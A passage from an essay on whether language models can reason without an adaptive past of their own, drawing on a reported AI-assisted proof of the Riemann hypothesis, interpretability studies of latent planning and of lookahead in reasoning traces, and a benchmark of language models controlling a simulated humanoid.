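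Such models have gone well beyond repeating conclusions they have read. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, in the newsletter Understanding AI (November 2026), reports that Alpöge found the proof with the company's model Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities (November 2026) certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge and Claude worked on the proof together,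 and no existing text contained it for the model to copy.

The theorem also concerns things that nobody can sense, such as the infinitely many primes, so it is an extreme case of a representation-hungry problem. This makes it hard to maintain that only creatures with an adaptive past of their own can reason about abstract things. One could still define reasoning as requiring bodily experience and so deny that a model reasons, but the claim would then be true by definition and would be no use to someone building a reasoning system.

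### How far ahead the models look

A correct proof reveals little about how a model works, so researchers have studied what happens inside models. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, examined five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion adjustable connections. They say that a model plans latently, meaning without writing the plan down, only if it has an inner representation of a later word that causes it both to produce that word and to choose earlier words that lead up to it.

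In their simplest test, models had to complete a sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To answer "accountant", a model has to write "an" first, although "a" is much more common in English. The two smallest models always wrote "a". The largest wrote "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that required it, and the models in between improved smoothly with size. Hanna and Ameisen then broke down the models' inner activity into parts with recognisable meanings, and found parts that represented the word to come. When they switched these parts off, models that had correctly written "an" did worse. When they multiplied the activity of these parts by five in cases where a model had failed, it wrote "an" far more often.

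Hanna and Ameisen found that language models rarely planned over a whole line of verse. They gave the models the first lines of 985 rhyming couplets, and the largest model completed about 60 per cent with a full rhyme. By changing the activity that represented a sound inside a large model, they could often make it end on a different rhyme. But the words before the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words had, so the model had chosen a sound without building the line towards it. Earlier researchers had found more foresight in a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which chose "rabbit" in advance and wrote a line that led there.

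Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can look like deliberation. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, had models play one another at a board game won by placing four pieces in a row on a four-by-nine grid. They analysed 9,696 reasoning texts from 14 models and recorded every move and reply considered in each. On average, the models looked between 1.00 and 3.48 moves ahead, counting each player's move separately. Researchers had previously inferred that people look four to six moves ahead in this game, and farther as they become more expert.

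Chen and colleagues then asked whether the models used what they had foreseen. They gave each position a score h for how good it looks at once, and a score r for how good it is after the opponent's best reply. A move is then worth

V = (1 − γ) h + γ r

where γ measures how much the player takes the reply into account. Suppose that move A looks excellent (h = 5) but allows a crushing reply (r = −10), while move B looks fair (h = 3) and stays fair (r = 2). A player with γ above one-seventh chooses B, and a player with γ near zero walks into the trap. For longer lookahead, Chen and colleagues applied the same rule at each further step. The value of γ that best fitted the choices was close to zero for every model they could fit.

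The researchers also edited the texts. In three models, deleting everything about the model's chosen move changed its final move in 32, 39 and 60 per cent of cases. Restoring only the passages about that move's immediate effects reduced these figures to between 2.5 and 4.5 per cent. Restoring the deeper passages as well made almost no difference. What the models wrote about distant consequences had little effect on their moves, whereas the Sokoban network acted on its plan.

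The comparison with people is rough, because Chen and colleagues worked out the models' searches from the text they wrote, while the earlier study inferred people's searches from their moves. They also used only one game. The analysis had to leave out the leading companies' models, which show only summaries of their reasoning, so it does not cover the strongest systems of 2026. Shallow search may even have been sensible. If a model's picture of the board becomes unreliable after a few imagined moves, it does better to ignore any later ones.

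A reasoner that searches shallowly in a game can still succeed in mathematics. Someone proving a theorem in Lean learns at once whether a step is valid, and an accepted step stays valid whatever comes later. A wrong attempt does no lasting harm, so in this respect a proof is more like Kirsh's jigsaw puzzle than his game of chess. The prover still has to judge which intermediate results are worth proving, which takes considerable foresight in a long proof.

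### Concepts that other people made

A defender of Gershenson can reply that language models learned from people who had bodies and childhoods. Lupyan et al. describe the vocabulary of a language as thousands of abstractions that earlier generations worked out and that are much easier to learn than to invent. To predict text well, a network has to learn these abstractions and much of the structure of the world people were writing about. On this account, a language model's reasoning grew out of human adaptive behaviour.

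People also inherit most of their concepts from others. As Lupyan et al. point out, very few of us could have invented number words, yet we learn them easily as children. If relying on inherited concepts disqualifies a language model as a reasoner, it disqualifies nearly every mathematician too. A model can also combine what it inherits into something new.

Language models still learn differently from people. A child connects "wet" with water on her hands, while a model that learns only from text has to get the meaning from other words, a circle that Harnad compared to a merry-go-round. Even so, models recover from text some of the relations between things that people perceive, such as which colours look alike. They also need vastly more language than any person hears. People inherit many concepts from others, but at some point our ancestors formed concepts that nobody had taught them, and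 we cannot learn how they did it from a network trained on human writing.

Language models are therefore counterexamples to the claim that every reasoner needs an adaptive past of its own, but they leave open whether reasoning first arose from adaptive behaviour. Lupyan et al. propose measuring how much language contributes by comparing networks trained on language with networks trained only on other data. They expect the networks trained without language to match animals but to struggle with analogies and with understanding what other people think.

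### From text to a body

Gershenson and Brooks expected reasoning to come after competence in moving and sensing. Language models have begun to acquire these abilities in the opposite order. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models ten tasks to perform with a simulated humanoid. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be between about 51 and 71 per cent, and a simulated body is easier to control than a real one. Still, a system that had learned mainly from text could make a simulated body do useful things without first developing Brooks's lower layers or going through the stages of an infant's development.

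The result partly supports Brooks's view that movement is harder than reasoning. The best language model tested on the humanoid failed in 39 of 100 attempts, in the same month that a language model helped to settle a question mathematicians had been unable to answer for more than 160 years. Movement may well be harder for a machine to master than mathematics, but language models did not have to master movement before they could do mathematics.
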